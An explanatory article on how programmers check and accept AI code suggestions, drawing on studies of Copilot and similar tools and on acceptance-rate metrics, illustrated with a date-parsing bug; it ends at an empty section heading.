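# How developers evaluate AI code suggestions, and how presentation affects what they accept

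## What is a code suggestion, and what does it mean to accept one?

A code suggestion is code that an AI tool proposes and that a person may accept, change or reject. The tools run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and programmers mostly use them inside an editor, the program in which they write code. One widely used tool, GitHub Copilot, works in several editors, including Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Because the models make mistakes, someone has to decide what to do with each suggestion. That may take a second if the tool shows one grey line at the cursor, or an afternoon if it produces a finished change to a dozen files.

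Take a small request. A British shop keeps order dates as its customers typed them, day first, so that 03/04/2026 means 3 April. A programmer needs a function that turns such text into a date the computer can calculate with, and a tool proposes this, in the language JavaScript:

```
function parseDate(text) {
  const [month, day, year] = text.split("/").map(Number);
  return new Date(year, month - 1, day);
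}
```

The code is tidy and runs, but it is wrong for this shop because it reads the month first and turns 3 April into 4 March. An order dated 25/12/2026 doesn't produce an error message, because JavaScript carries the surplus months into later years and returns 12 January 2028. Only dates whose day and month are the same number, such as 05/05/2026, come out right. Swapping `month` and `day` in the second line fixes the function.

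### The forms a suggestion can take

An inline completion is suggested code that appears as grey text at the programmer's cursor. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how Copilot produced one in August 2022. When a programmer paused after typing, for example, `function parseDate(text) {`, the tool built a prompt from part of the code in the file, sent it to the model and, after a short delay, showed the answer. The display has changed little since. In VS Code, Tab accepts the suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line, according to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. In Xcode, Apple's editor, Tab accepts only the first line of a Copilot suggestion and Option+Tab accepts all of it, according to GitHub's guide to code suggestions. An "accepted" suggestion can therefore be one word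 or a whole function.

Rejection is harder to interpret. Each entry in the logs that Mozannar and colleagues used holds a time, an action (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt and the suggestion. A programmer who keeps typing is counted as having rejected the suggestion. The entry is the same whether the programmer read the date function, noticed the reversed month and day, and started a better version, or never looked at the suggestion.

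A completion list is a small menu of names. When a programmer types `Date.`, the editor lists names that can follow the dot, such as `parse`. In VS Code these names come from a language service, a program that analyses the code by the rules of its language, so the list need not involve an AI model. Microsoft's *IntelliSense* explains that Tab or Enter inserts the selected name and that the editor selects the top name by default. In JavaScript, typing a semicolon can also accept the name. Because Enter accepts the selected name, a programmer who only wanted a new line may accept one by accident, and Microsoft provides a setting to prevent this.

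Copilot may also offer several complete versions of `parseDate` for the same place. The programmer can page through them one at a time with arrows, or open a panel that shows more of them at once. Clicking the numbered button under a version in the panel accepts it, and closing the panel rejects them all. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a VS Code extension, built to compare models, that showed two completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the upper one, Shift+Tab accepted the lower, and continuing to type accepted neither. Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices between completions, at a median of seven seconds after the pair appeared. Each choice records a preference between two pieces of code, and both may read the month first.

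In a chat, the programmer asks in ordinary words and gets an answer that mixes explanation with blocks of code. According to Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot Chat view features*, the programmer can then click a button to apply a block to the right place in the file, insert it at the cursor, or copy it. GitHub's reference for Copilot's usage statistics says that a click on any of the built-in buttons, including Copy, counts as acceptance, but selecting the code and pressing Ctrl+C does not. The statistics therefore include someone who clicks Copy to try the date function in a scratch file, but not someone who copies it with Ctrl+C and pastes it into the shop's software. GitHub also counts every code block in an answer as a separate output. If the chat offers three versions of `parseDate` and the programmer clicks Copy on one, the statistics show three outputs and one acceptance, even though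 the programmer got what they asked for.

Suppose next that the function already exists and the programmer asks for a version that rejects impossible dates. The tool now proposes an edit to existing code, and the editor shows it as a diff, a display of the lines that a change removes (in red) and adds (in green). In VS Code, the user can accept or undo these changes one by one, file by file or all at once, using buttons that Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* calls Keep and Undo. The edits are saved to disk before the user presses Keep, so a test run already uses the new code, and pressing Keep only clears the "pending" mark. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* still describes the edits as unsaved until the user accepts them, but the newer guide contradicts this. If the user does nothing, the tool's edit therefore stays in place, whereas ignoring a grey inline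 completion leaves the code as it was. Edits can also be accepted without a deliberate click, because VS Code automatically keeps the pending edits in any files the programmer stages, that is, marks for the next saved version of the project.

In VS Code, the Keep and Undo buttons cover changes that an agent makes with supported editing tools. An agent can also change a file by running a command or a script. Those changes do not come with the buttons, so the programmer has to find them in the project's list of changed files.

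A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps to produce a change. The programmer describes the task and may do something else while the agent works. The agent often returns a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone reviews before it is merged. The reviewer sees a description and a diff of every file involved, in which `parseDate` may be four lines among hundreds. The change can be accepted twice. In its guide to the Copilot app, GitHub tells the user to read the diff, run the program and accept the change before creating the pull request. Later someone, perhaps a colleague, decides whether to merge it, and the merge is the acceptance that matters to the team.

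The usual statistics for suggestions do not apply to this form. GitHub leaves agents' edits out of its count of lines suggested but includes them in its count of lines added, so dividing lines added by lines suggested may give more than 100%. For pull requests, GitHub reports other measures, such as how many Copilot created, how many were merged and how long merging took.

### Terms for good and bad decisions

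The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts. It is popular partly because it is easy to compute for inline completions, where the tool records every suggestion it displays and every press of Tab.

Persistence is how much accepted code remains unchanged after a given time, such as an hour or a month. Persistence is low when a programmer accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later, but high persistence doesn't show that the suggestion was correct. Someone who accepts the date function and then swaps `month` and `day` to fix a serious error leaves nearly every character unchanged, and someone who doesn't notice the error may leave the whole suggestion unchanged.

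Two further terms depend on whether the suggestion was right. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, for example because the programmer distrusts the tool or finds the code unfamiliar. As rates, over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right suggestions that a person rejects. "Right" always means right for the purpose, so the month-first function would be right for a shop in Chicago. An editor's log does not record whether a suggestion was right, so measurements of over-reliance usually come from experiments in which the researchers know the correct answer beforehand.

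Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's proposal over one's own judgement or other evidence. For example, a programmer might know that the shop writes the day first, see that the suggested function puts `month` first, and accept it anyway because they assume the tool must be right. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A programmer in a hurry may accept the same function without having formed any judgement of their own.

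Anchoring is the influence of the first item a person sees on their later judgements. A programmer who has read a suggested version of `parseDate` that splits the text at the slashes may judge the next version by how similar it is to the first, or write a replacement that works the same way without considering a tested date library. Anchoring can therefore affect the code even when the programmer rejects the suggestion.

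### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Developer A accepts 50 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Developer B accepts 30 right and 20 wrong. Both would appear on a dashboard with the same acceptance rate, 50%. For comparison, the other rows of the table show three simpler ways of deciding which suggestions to accept.

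| Who decides | Right ones accepted (of 70) | Wrong ones accepted (of 30) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| Developer B | 30 | 20 | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| A coin toss, on average | 35 | 15 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A perfect judge | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

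Developer A is too cautious and rejects 20 usable pieces of code, but accepts no wrong code. Developer B does worse than the coin at both keeping usable code and rejecting wrong code. Forty percent of the code B accepts is wrong.

The reason is plain once the rate is written out. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *u* the rate of under-reliance and *o* the rate of over-reliance. Then

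acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

The acceptance rate is 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0 for A and 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.67 for B, or about 0.5 for both. The dashboard shows only this rate. It doesn't show the share of suggestions that are good, or how often the programmer accepts good and bad ones. A rise in the acceptance rate may therefore mean that the model has improved, that the programmer has stopped rejecting good code, or that the programmer has stopped reading the suggestions.

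In its introduction to Copilot's usage statistics, GitHub treats a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions as a sign that the suggestions are relevant and useful. It also proposes using the trend in that rate to judge whether developers trust the tool. Treating the rate as a measure of trust is easier to defend, because people do accept more from a source they trust, but the example shows that the rate is little evidence of whether the trust is deserved. GitHub advises customers to look at several signals together.

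A company that uses acceptance as a target faces a further difficulty. Mozannar and colleagues, working with the 2022 version of Copilot, found that choosing which suggestion to show by how likely the programmer is to accept it can lower the quality of suggestions, because it can favour partial completions over complete pieces of code. For the date function, such a system might offer only the step that splits the text at the slashes. Few programmers would object to that line, but they would still have to write the part where the mistake happens. This incentive does not depend on a particular model, though models have changed a great deal since 2022.

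To measure developers' judgement, one has to know which suggestions were right, and count how often developers accept wrong suggestions separately from how often they reject right ones. Acceptance alone does not provide this information.

### How much code AI now writes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a coding agent, says in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code base in September 2026, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define "contribution" and that the figure rests on internal records no outside party has verified.

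Sonar, a company that sells code checking, regularly surveys developers. NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds* reports that in the latest survey, developers estimated that AI generates or "significantly assists with" an average of 65% of the code they commit, meaning save to a project's history. In the previous survey, of over 1,100 professional developers, the estimate was 42%.

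Agents' pull requests are easier to count than lines of code. According to GitHub's annual report, agents opened over 40% of all pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March (cited in Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Fiona Chen and James Stratton's Harvard study of more than 700 software companies found a lower share for March, 10.8% (cited in UA.News, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). The difference in samples may partly explain the gap, since the study covers companies while GitHub counts the whole platform, including private hobby projects.

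## How do programmers check suggested code?

Checking is anything a programmer does to find out whether suggested code is right, such as reading it, running it, testing it or looking something up. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) is an early and detailed account of how people do this, based on watching 20 people program with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex models. Fifteen participants came from universities and five from industry, and nine had used Copilot before. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on a task in Python, Rust, Haskell or Java, talked through what they were doing, and answered questions afterwards. Some built part of the server or client of a chat program, some computed and plotted number sequences, and the rest solved a text puzzle from a programming competition.

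Barke and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that doesn't start from a hypothesis. They labelled what people did in the recordings, grouped the labels, and designed new tasks when an emerging pattern needed a closer look. This helps discover what kinds of checking exist but works poorly for measuring how common each kind is, because the participants were few and came through personal contacts, Twitter and Reddit.

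### The steps of checking

Programmers first glance at the suggestion, which may take a fraction of a second. Participants looked for words they expected to see, such as the name of a function or variable, and for control structures, the loops and branches that decide the order in which code runs. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion because it used a loop and they wanted a function that calls itself. Barke and colleagues call this "pattern matching" and connect it to research from the 1980s, in which programmers who saw code briefly answered questions about its control flow better than questions about its data. If that still holds, a glance is badly suited to checking the date function from the British shop, because `parseDate` has the structure a programmer would expect and its only mistake is in which number goes where.

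Close reading takes longer. One participant said they always went through the code line by line, and another felt that their role had changed from writing code to reviewing it. Someone who reads `parseDate` carefully will notice that `month` comes first, but will recognise the mistake only if they remember how the shop writes its dates.

The programmer can also run the code, either as part of the whole program or in a scratchpad that executes a line or two at a time. A participant working in Haskell, for example, tested a suggested function for pairing neighbouring letters on the text "helloworld". Each run shows what the code does with one input, so a programmer who tries the date function only on 05/05/2026 will not see the mistake.

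Many people look for less than that. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) categorizes scientists' accounts of how they check code. The most common, at 52.8%, was running the code and seeing that it produced no errors, a check that `parseDate` passes. Only 22.5% of the accounts mentioned examining the printed or saved output, 19.4% reading the code, and 16.2% looking at a plot. The scientists chose what to write down, so these figures probably miss habits too ordinary to mention, such as a first glance. Barke and colleagues, who observed their participants directly, saw them examine code more often than run it.

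A test is code that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer fixed in advance. A test that expects 3 April from 03/04/2026 exposes the mistake, and will catch it again if someone reintroduces it later. But whoever writes the test has to know that the day comes first. If the test is based on the same wrong assumption as the function, it will pass. Only 2.8% of the scientists' accounts clearly described a test suite.

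Static tools analyse code without running it. The most familiar is the type checker, which catches errors such as using text where a program needs a number. Several of Barke and colleagues' participants working in Rust, which has strict types, relied on a type checker instead of running their code. One never ran their program, although the researchers had designed the task to encourage testing. That participant explained that they would have run it often in Python. A type checker would not flag `parseDate`, because the day and the month are both numbers.

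Some programmers also use automated checks on their own code. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a trial of a coding assistant at AUMOVIO, an automotive company where safety rules require developers to trace code to a requirement and check it before saving it to the project. The assistant's most-used function was "verify", which developers ran on existing code as well as code the assistant had generated. Because these safety demands are unusual, the trial may not reflect how programmers work in other fields.

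Documentation helps when a suggestion uses a function the programmer doesn't know. One participant accepted code for reading a file and then looked up Python's `splitlines` in the official manual. Another checked the arguments of a plotting function in the documentation built into the editor. For the date function, the manual would explain that the code uses `month - 1` because JavaScript counts months from zero, but it wouldn't show how this shop's customers write dates.

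After some or all of these checks, the programmer keeps, edits or removes the code, and often runs it again after an edit. Tan, Long and colleagues (2024), in *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, studied 27 computer science students who used Copilot, Tabnine or CodeGeeX. The students' main reasons for changing suggested code were output in the wrong format, flawed logic and a style that didn't match their own.

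A programmer can't find the mistake in `parseDate` with any of these methods without using a fact from outside the code, that the shop writes the day first. Comparing code with its purpose is therefore a separate check. It was the most common one in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents. Sixty-three percent said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs, and 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks. Even so, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

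### Acceleration and exploration

Programmers rarely go through all of these steps. Barke and colleagues' main finding is that the steps a programmer chooses depend on whether they already know what to do next.

In the mode called acceleration, the programmer knows the next step and uses the tool to get there faster. This usually happened after participants had broken the task into small, well-understood pieces. A programmer who types `text.sp` and sees the grey text complete it to `text.split("/")` only has to confirm that they were about to write the same thing. Participants accepted short completions like this almost without comment. They fixed a suggestion only if the repair was obvious. For example, one accepted a call to a function named `handshake`, found that no such function existed, and corrected the name. Participants disliked long suggestions because they had to stop and read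 them, and one dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses the tool to find out. Participants explored when they had to use an unfamiliar library, or when code didn't work and they couldn't tell why. They wrote comments describing what they wanted, looked through several versions in Copilot's panel, and used the slower checks: reading the code carefully, running it, using static tools and consulting documentation. They were also more willing to accept imperfect code and edit it. One accepted 40 lines because they were close enough to modify. Another accepted 15 lines and immediately deleted most of them, keeping only the branching structure.

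In total, participants spent 248.6 minutes interacting with Copilot in exploration and 104.7 minutes in acceleration. The task affected the balance. Those who had to use unfamiliar network or plotting functions mostly explored, while one participant who saw early how to solve the text puzzle spent 15.8 minutes accelerating and 3.4 exploring.

Barke and colleagues also measured how participants divided their checking time between reading code, running it and looking up documentation. They couldn't time the use of static tools, which work in the background. Documentation took a larger share in exploration, as one would expect, but running code took a larger share in acceleration, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that code is often too incomplete to run during exploration, and that careful reading takes up so much time there that running code gets a smaller share. Participants spent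 the most time running code in the task that drew a plot, even though the text puzzle came with a ready-made test case. The researchers suspect that people like looking at a picture.

In acceleration, programmers know what code they expect, so they can compare a suggestion with it quickly, but only shallowly. In exploration, they check more carefully but are less able to judge the code. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. They never found the cause, spent a long time adding code for an unrelated problem, and didn't finish the task. Another participant, whose plot was faulty, said they understood the generated code less well than they would have understood their own.

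To check the theory further, one of the researchers applied the same labels to five live-streamed recordings of people programming with Copilot. The streamers accelerated on well-defined tasks, explored on open ones and used the same kinds of checks. This shows that the behaviour also occurs outside a researcher's session, although the streamers were talking to an audience and the researcher labelling the recordings already had the theory in mind.

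### How much time checking takes

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked programmers what they were thinking between entries in an editor's log, since the log doesn't record this. They recruited 21 people from their own large organisation, including software engineers, researchers and graduate interns. Eleven had never used Copilot. Each participant worked for up to 20 minutes on one of eight tasks, almost always in Python, using the August 2022 version of Copilot.

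Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of the session, which a labelling tool had cut into segments wherever a suggestion appeared or the participant acted on one. For each segment, the participant chose one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, or thinking about and verifying a suggestion. They could also write in a different activity or press "I don't know". The 21 sessions produced 3,137 labels. People can misreport their own thoughts, but these participants reported within minutes and had the recording in front of them.

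Verifying suggestions took more time than any other activity, 22.4% of the average session. Writing new functionality came second with about 14%. Verifying was the largest activity for only six of the 21 participants, but all except one spent at least a tenth of the session on it. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3% of the time. All activities related to Copilot, which also included waiting for suggestions, writing prompts and accepting code to check later, filled about half the session.

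The 22.4% figure leaves out some of the time participants spent checking suggestions. Running and testing code had its own label, as did looking up documentation. Some of that time must have gone into finding out whether suggestions were right, though some went into the participants' own code. However, the "verifying" label also covered thinking about a suggestion in general, such as whether it was useful.

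The percentages also don't show whether Copilot saved programmers time or slowed them down. No participant did a task without it, so there is nothing to compare against, and reading a correct function may take less time than writing one. The percentages were measured with Copilot's model and display as they were in 2022. A better model leaves fewer mistakes for programmers to find, but they have more to read if the tool proposes larger changes.

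### Accepting first and checking later

One of the 12 activities was "deferring thought for later", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and intending to do so afterwards. Participants chose this label 61 times.

Programmers have practical reasons to postpone checking a suggestion until after they accept it. Inline completions appeared in uniform grey, without the colours that editors use to distinguish names, text and keywords, so some people accepted them to make them easier to read. Copilot also often suggested code one line at a time. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a suggested line calls a function named `cost`, which doesn't exist until Copilot proposes it several lines later. The programmer has to accept the first line to see the later code needed to judge it. Programmers also have to add a completion to the file before they can run it, test it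 or give it to a type checker.

Mozannar and colleagues expected people to postpone checking mainly for long suggestions. The data didn't support this. Postponed suggestions averaged about 76 characters and those that participants had verified first about 69, a difference that could easily be chance. What happened after acceptance differed far more:

| | Verified before accepting | Checking postponed |
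|---|---|---|
| Average verification time before accepting | 4.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average including verification after accepting | 7.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Followed by verification after accepting | 19% | 53% |
| Accepted code later edited | 18% | 53% |

Measuring only the time until the programmer presses Tab misses nearly four-fifths of the verification for postponed suggestions. Participants looked again at about one in five of the suggestions they had verified first. The 53% in the third row counts only verification that followed immediately. Participants may have returned to the other suggestions later, but no rule ensured that they did.

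*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) compared Copilot with IntelliSense, the ordinary completion list in VS Code. The 24 participants, all but one students, each did one Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense. The tasks were editing a table, collecting links from a web page and plotting data, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Participants could also search the web.

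Nineteen of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, mainly because it gave them something to start from and saved them searching. Average times were 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, but five people failed to finish with Copilot, compared with two with IntelliSense. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that Copilot helped or harmed performance, only that people can strongly prefer a tool without a measurable gain in speed or success.

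The recordings show that in three of the five failures with Copilot, incorrect suggestions led participants into long debugging. One participant accepted code, saying they would work out later what it did. The same person accepted a pattern-matching expression for finding links in a web page, a method that is very hard to get right, and spent the session trying to repair it instead of switching to a better method. They had noticed that the code was wrong but underestimated the work needed to fix it. When suggested code had errors, twelve participants tried to repair it, and seven said they would rewrite all of it without attempting a repair.

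Vaithilingam and colleagues also report eight instances of "over-reliance". In one, a participant decided to trust the tool. They seem to use the term for accepting code without checking it, whether or not the code was wrong. Accepting a correct suggestion this way is careless but does the programmer no harm.

The habit of accepting first extends beyond Copilot. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025) studied how two groups of ten computer science students used Amazon's CodeWhisperer. They recorded the first group's screens and used what they learned to build a VS Code extension that logged the second group's insertions, deletions, pastes and movements in and out of the editor. Students commonly accepted a suggestion for the end of a line and then adjusted it. One student saved typing by accepting a suggested comment about printing one's favourite colour, deleting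 more than half of it, and using the opening words to begin a different instruction.

In the log, the share of generated code lines that survived unchanged in the students' final files rose from 39% in the first pair of tasks to 58% in the second and 65% in the third. Javahar and colleagues suggest that the students came to trust the tool, or that harder tasks made them accept more. The students may also have checked less as the day went on. Because everyone did the easier tasks first, the data can't separate these explanations. The extension also had to infer which insertions came from CodeWhisperer. When a student left the editor, the log didn't show whether they were reading documentation or taking a break.

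A click on "accept" may mean that the programmer has judged the code to be right, or that they want to see it in colour, run it, keep its structure or save some typing. Suppose a programmer accepts 100 suggestions and postpones checking 20 of them. At the rates that Mozannar and colleagues measured, the programmer will edit about 11 of those 20 and about 14 of the other 80. A dashboard would still show 100 acceptances, although the programmer changed about a quarter of them. The nine postponed suggestions left unedited are also ambiguous, because the programmer may have found them correct or forgotten to check them.

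Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting how much accepted code is still there after, say, ten minutes, so that the count leaves out suggestions the programmer accepted only to look at and then deleted.

Measurements of over-reliance also depend on when errors are counted. Suppose a programmer accepts a suggested `parseDate`, tests it on 03/04/2026, and fixes it by swapping `month` and `day`. Counting errors at acceptance would include this one, but counting errors in the finished program would not. Both counts are useful, since repairs take time, but the second is closer to what the software's users care about.

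### Experts and novices

The studies above support the claim that experts check suggestions differently from novices, but not that they check more carefully. Barke and colleagues' participants who used the task's language professionally spent more of their time in acceleration than those who knew it less well, and so did those who had used Copilot before. Experts therefore relied more on the glance. They learn more from a glance because they can compare the suggestion with a clearer idea of the code they want, but the time they spent doesn't show how many mistakes they caught.

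Knowing how to solve the problem seemed to matter more than knowing the language. One participant wasn't comfortable in Python but understood the steps the program needed, and could use Copilot to work faster, as an expert would. An undergraduate who had let Copilot's suggestions guide the work made less progress than anyone else on the same task, and said afterwards that they had depended on it too much.

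Mozannar and colleagues found that the ten participants with more professional experience accepted 30.0% of suggestions, compared with 37.6% for the eleven with less. Acceptance rates varied by more than that within each group, and the researchers concluded that they had too few participants to tell whether experience matters. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that experienced programmers judge code better, since they may reject good code because they already know what they want to write.

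Tan and colleagues gave each of their 27 students one task with an AI tool and a similar task without. The tools generally shortened the work, but they could lengthen it for students who had programmed longer than their classmates. Only three people tried each combination of tool and type of task, so this difference is a hint at most. One plausible reason for it is that more experienced programmers take about as long as others to read a suggestion but save less time by not writing the code themselves.

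The evidence on beginners is mostly about what they expect. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *It’s Weird That it Knows What I Want*, observed and interviewed students using Copilot for the first time on an assignment in an introductory course. Most thought it would help them write code faster, but they also worried about not understanding the code and becoming reliant on it. The worry about understanding is reasonable, because reading a suggestion is of little use to someone who can't yet follow it. A beginner can still check the code by running it, but only if they know what a correct result looks like.

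### Why programmers choose one check over another

Researchers can thus list the ways people check code and give rough times for some of them. They know much less about why a programmer under a deadline reads one suggestion closely and only runs another, or when a programmer decides they have checked enough. Määttä, Arif and colleagues plan to study these questions in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (July 2026), a registered report, which is a research plan published before the study is carried out. After a literature review they describe as non-exhaustive, they name *Grounded Copilot* as the closest predecessor and see a need for a coherent theory of how professionals evaluate generated code.

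Määttä and colleagues have finished one part of their work, a survey of 163 software professionals working in Finland, run from December 2025 to February 2026. Fifty-one respondents wrote about whether they check AI-generated code differently from code written by people, and 103 wrote about whether their trust in the tools had changed. So far the researchers have reported who responded, for instance that nearly half had less than ten years of experience, but not what the respondents do or believe.

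Määttä and colleagues next plan to interview 20 to 50 people. They will ask each person to describe situations from their own work and how they would evaluate the code, then ask repeatedly why that choice matters. Someone who refuses to let an AI tool review AI-generated code might first answer that they would lose track of the code, and eventually that their professional integrity is at stake. The researchers hope that such goals change more slowly than the tools, and so could help predict what people will do as the tools improve. Interviews can reveal reasons that a log or recording can't, but they can't establish whether people check as carefully as they say or whether the checks find the mistakes.

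The plan also covers ways of checking code that the 2022 studies did not describe, such as asking an AI tool to criticise or test it. Only a minority of people seem to do this so far. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 2.8% of the accounts mentioned asking the tool to explain its code, and in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 12% of developers said they used another AI tool to review an agent's work. But there is considerable pressure to find alternatives to reading the code. Of the developers who answered a question about line-by-line review, 69% agreed that it couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Määttä and colleagues intend to begin their interviews with situations in which people struggle to keep up.

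## What decides whether a suggestion is accepted?

Recordings of a few dozen people show how programmers check suggestions. Usage logs contain less detail about each decision but cover far more decisions, so they can show which suggestions programmers tend to accept. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company, where an in-house tool offered inline completions. The abstract gives 66,329 interactions and the body 66,239, probably because of swapped digits.

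Jiang and colleagues described each suggestion by about fifty features. Some summarised the developer's previous seven days, such as the share of suggestions they had accepted, and others did the same for the project. The rest described the moment of the suggestion, including its length, the time the model took and the hour of the day. The researchers then compared accepted with rejected suggestions, one feature at a time, and kept a feature only if the difference was statistically significant and large enough. They measured size with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion has a higher value than a randomly chosen rejected one, minus the chance that it has a lower value. They required a delta of at least 0.147 in either direction, which is still a small difference.

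| | Higher for accepted suggestions | Lower for accepted suggestions | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, past week | Share and number accepted, time between suggestions, average length, average generation time | | Amount of code written by hand, amount of editing after acceptance |
| Project, past week | Share and number accepted, average generation time | Amount of code before the cursor | Average length |
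| The suggestion and its moment | | Version of the editor | Length, generation time, similarity to the code above, working day or not, time of day |

The least surprising predictor of acceptance is how often a developer has accepted suggestions before. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a loop in which satisfied developers come to trust the tool and accept more. The same pattern would appear if some developers had routine work that suits the tool, or if some accepted nearly everything without reading it. The logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

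Developers who received suggestions less often also tended to be more likely to accept them. Several developers at the company had complained that constant suggestions broke their concentration. Accepted suggestions tended to have less code before the cursor, which may mean that people accept more help when a file or feature is new and there is little to build on.

Accepted suggestions came disproportionately from older versions of the editor, which is harder to explain. The company didn't disclose which model had produced which suggestion, but confirmed that newer editor versions generally corresponded to newer models. According to the company, its libraries had changed while the model's training data had not, so the suggestions fitted the code increasingly poorly. Nobody tested this explanation, and other changes during the six months could also account for the pattern.

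### Predicting the decision before the display

Jiang and colleagues used 12 of these features to build CSAP, a small neural network that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion. They trained it on the first 80% of the logs and tested it on the last 20%, where it was right 97.3% of the time.

CSAP's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the reported figures imply that developers accepted only about one test suggestion in ten. A program that always predicted "rejected" would therefore be about 90% accurate. Both the filter the company already used, at 57.4%, and a language model given the same features in a prompt, at 86.4%, did worse than that. CSAP does improve on always predicting "rejected". If developers would accept 100 out of 1,000 suggestions, it would let through about 86 of those 100 and only about 14 of the other 900. On a test set with equal numbers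 of accepted and rejected suggestions, it scored 92.2%.

CSAP's accuracy depends most on two features, the editor version and the developer's past acceptance ratio. Accuracy falls to 89.9% without the first and to 90.8% without the second. Neither feature describes the code in the suggestion. If a company used CSAP to decide which suggestions to hide, a careful developer who rejects many suggestions would see fewer of them than one who often accepts wrong code.

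In older data from GitHub Copilot, the suggestion itself mattered more. For *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues trained a predictor of acceptance on data from the 2022 version of Copilot. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranked the accepted one higher about 80% of the time. This fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the predictor used only information about the surrounding code and the session. The two most useful features were the confidence Copilot's model reported and the suggestion's length. The logs that Jiang and colleagues describe contain no measure of the model's confidence, which may partly explain why so little about the individual suggestion stood out.

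The predictor also identified two kinds of suggestion that programmers were very likely to reject. Some consisted of a single bracket or comma, perhaps too small to notice. Others completed a word the programmer was already typing, such as `agonal()` after `di`, and may have taken longer to read than to type.

What the programmer is doing at the time also seems to matter. Mozannar and colleagues predicted whether the 21 people who had labelled recordings of their own sessions would accept each suggestion. Adding the labels raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. Part of this gain may be trivial, because the label for postponed checking nearly records the decision itself. Still, a programmer who is thinking about something else may reject a good suggestion without considering it.

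The programming language also makes some difference. In its review of earlier work, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a firm whose developers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions on average, with the highest rates in Go, TypeScript, Python and Java.

### Speed, length and working hours

Programmers are less likely to accept a suggestion that arrives late. In Copilot Arena, which showed users two completions together, Chi and colleagues found that the longer users waited for the slower of the two, the less often they chose either. The researchers therefore changed how the system paired models to avoid slow combinations, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The link between waiting and accepting is a correlation, and slow models may differ from fast ones in other ways.

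Randomised trials at Meta give firmer evidence. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company sped up CodeCompose, its in-house inline completion tool, and compared engineers who had each improvement with engineers who didn't. One improvement made the beginning of a long suggestion available about 2.5 times sooner. With this change, the tool displayed 13% more suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 8%.

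A second improvement shortened the median generation time by 29%. Engineers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, but the acceptance rate, the usual measure of success, fell slightly. Dunay and colleagues suspect that the faster tool had begun showing suggestions at unpromising moments. If someone rejects a suggestion and types one more letter, the next suggestion is unlikely to be accepted.

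Jiang and colleagues found that accepted suggestions were associated with longer generation times. They argue from this that developers care more about quality than about waiting, and advise companies not to focus on speed alone. Their data support this argument only weakly. Acceptance was linked to the average generation time over a developer's or project's past week, but the time a particular suggestion took made no clear difference. Also, in most tools a slow suggestion reaches only people who have stopped typing long enough to see it, and those people may be the ones who want help.

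The evidence on length is similarly mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' logs, a suggestion's length didn't distinguish accepted code from rejected code, although developers who usually received longer suggestions accepted more of them. Length was among the best predictors of acceptance in the 2022 Copilot data, but the ranking of predictors doesn't show whether longer or shorter suggestions were accepted more often.

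Earlier research suggested that developers accept more suggestions outside working hours, so Jiang and colleagues included the day and the time of day in their analysis. Neither made a clear difference.

### When a tool should stay silent

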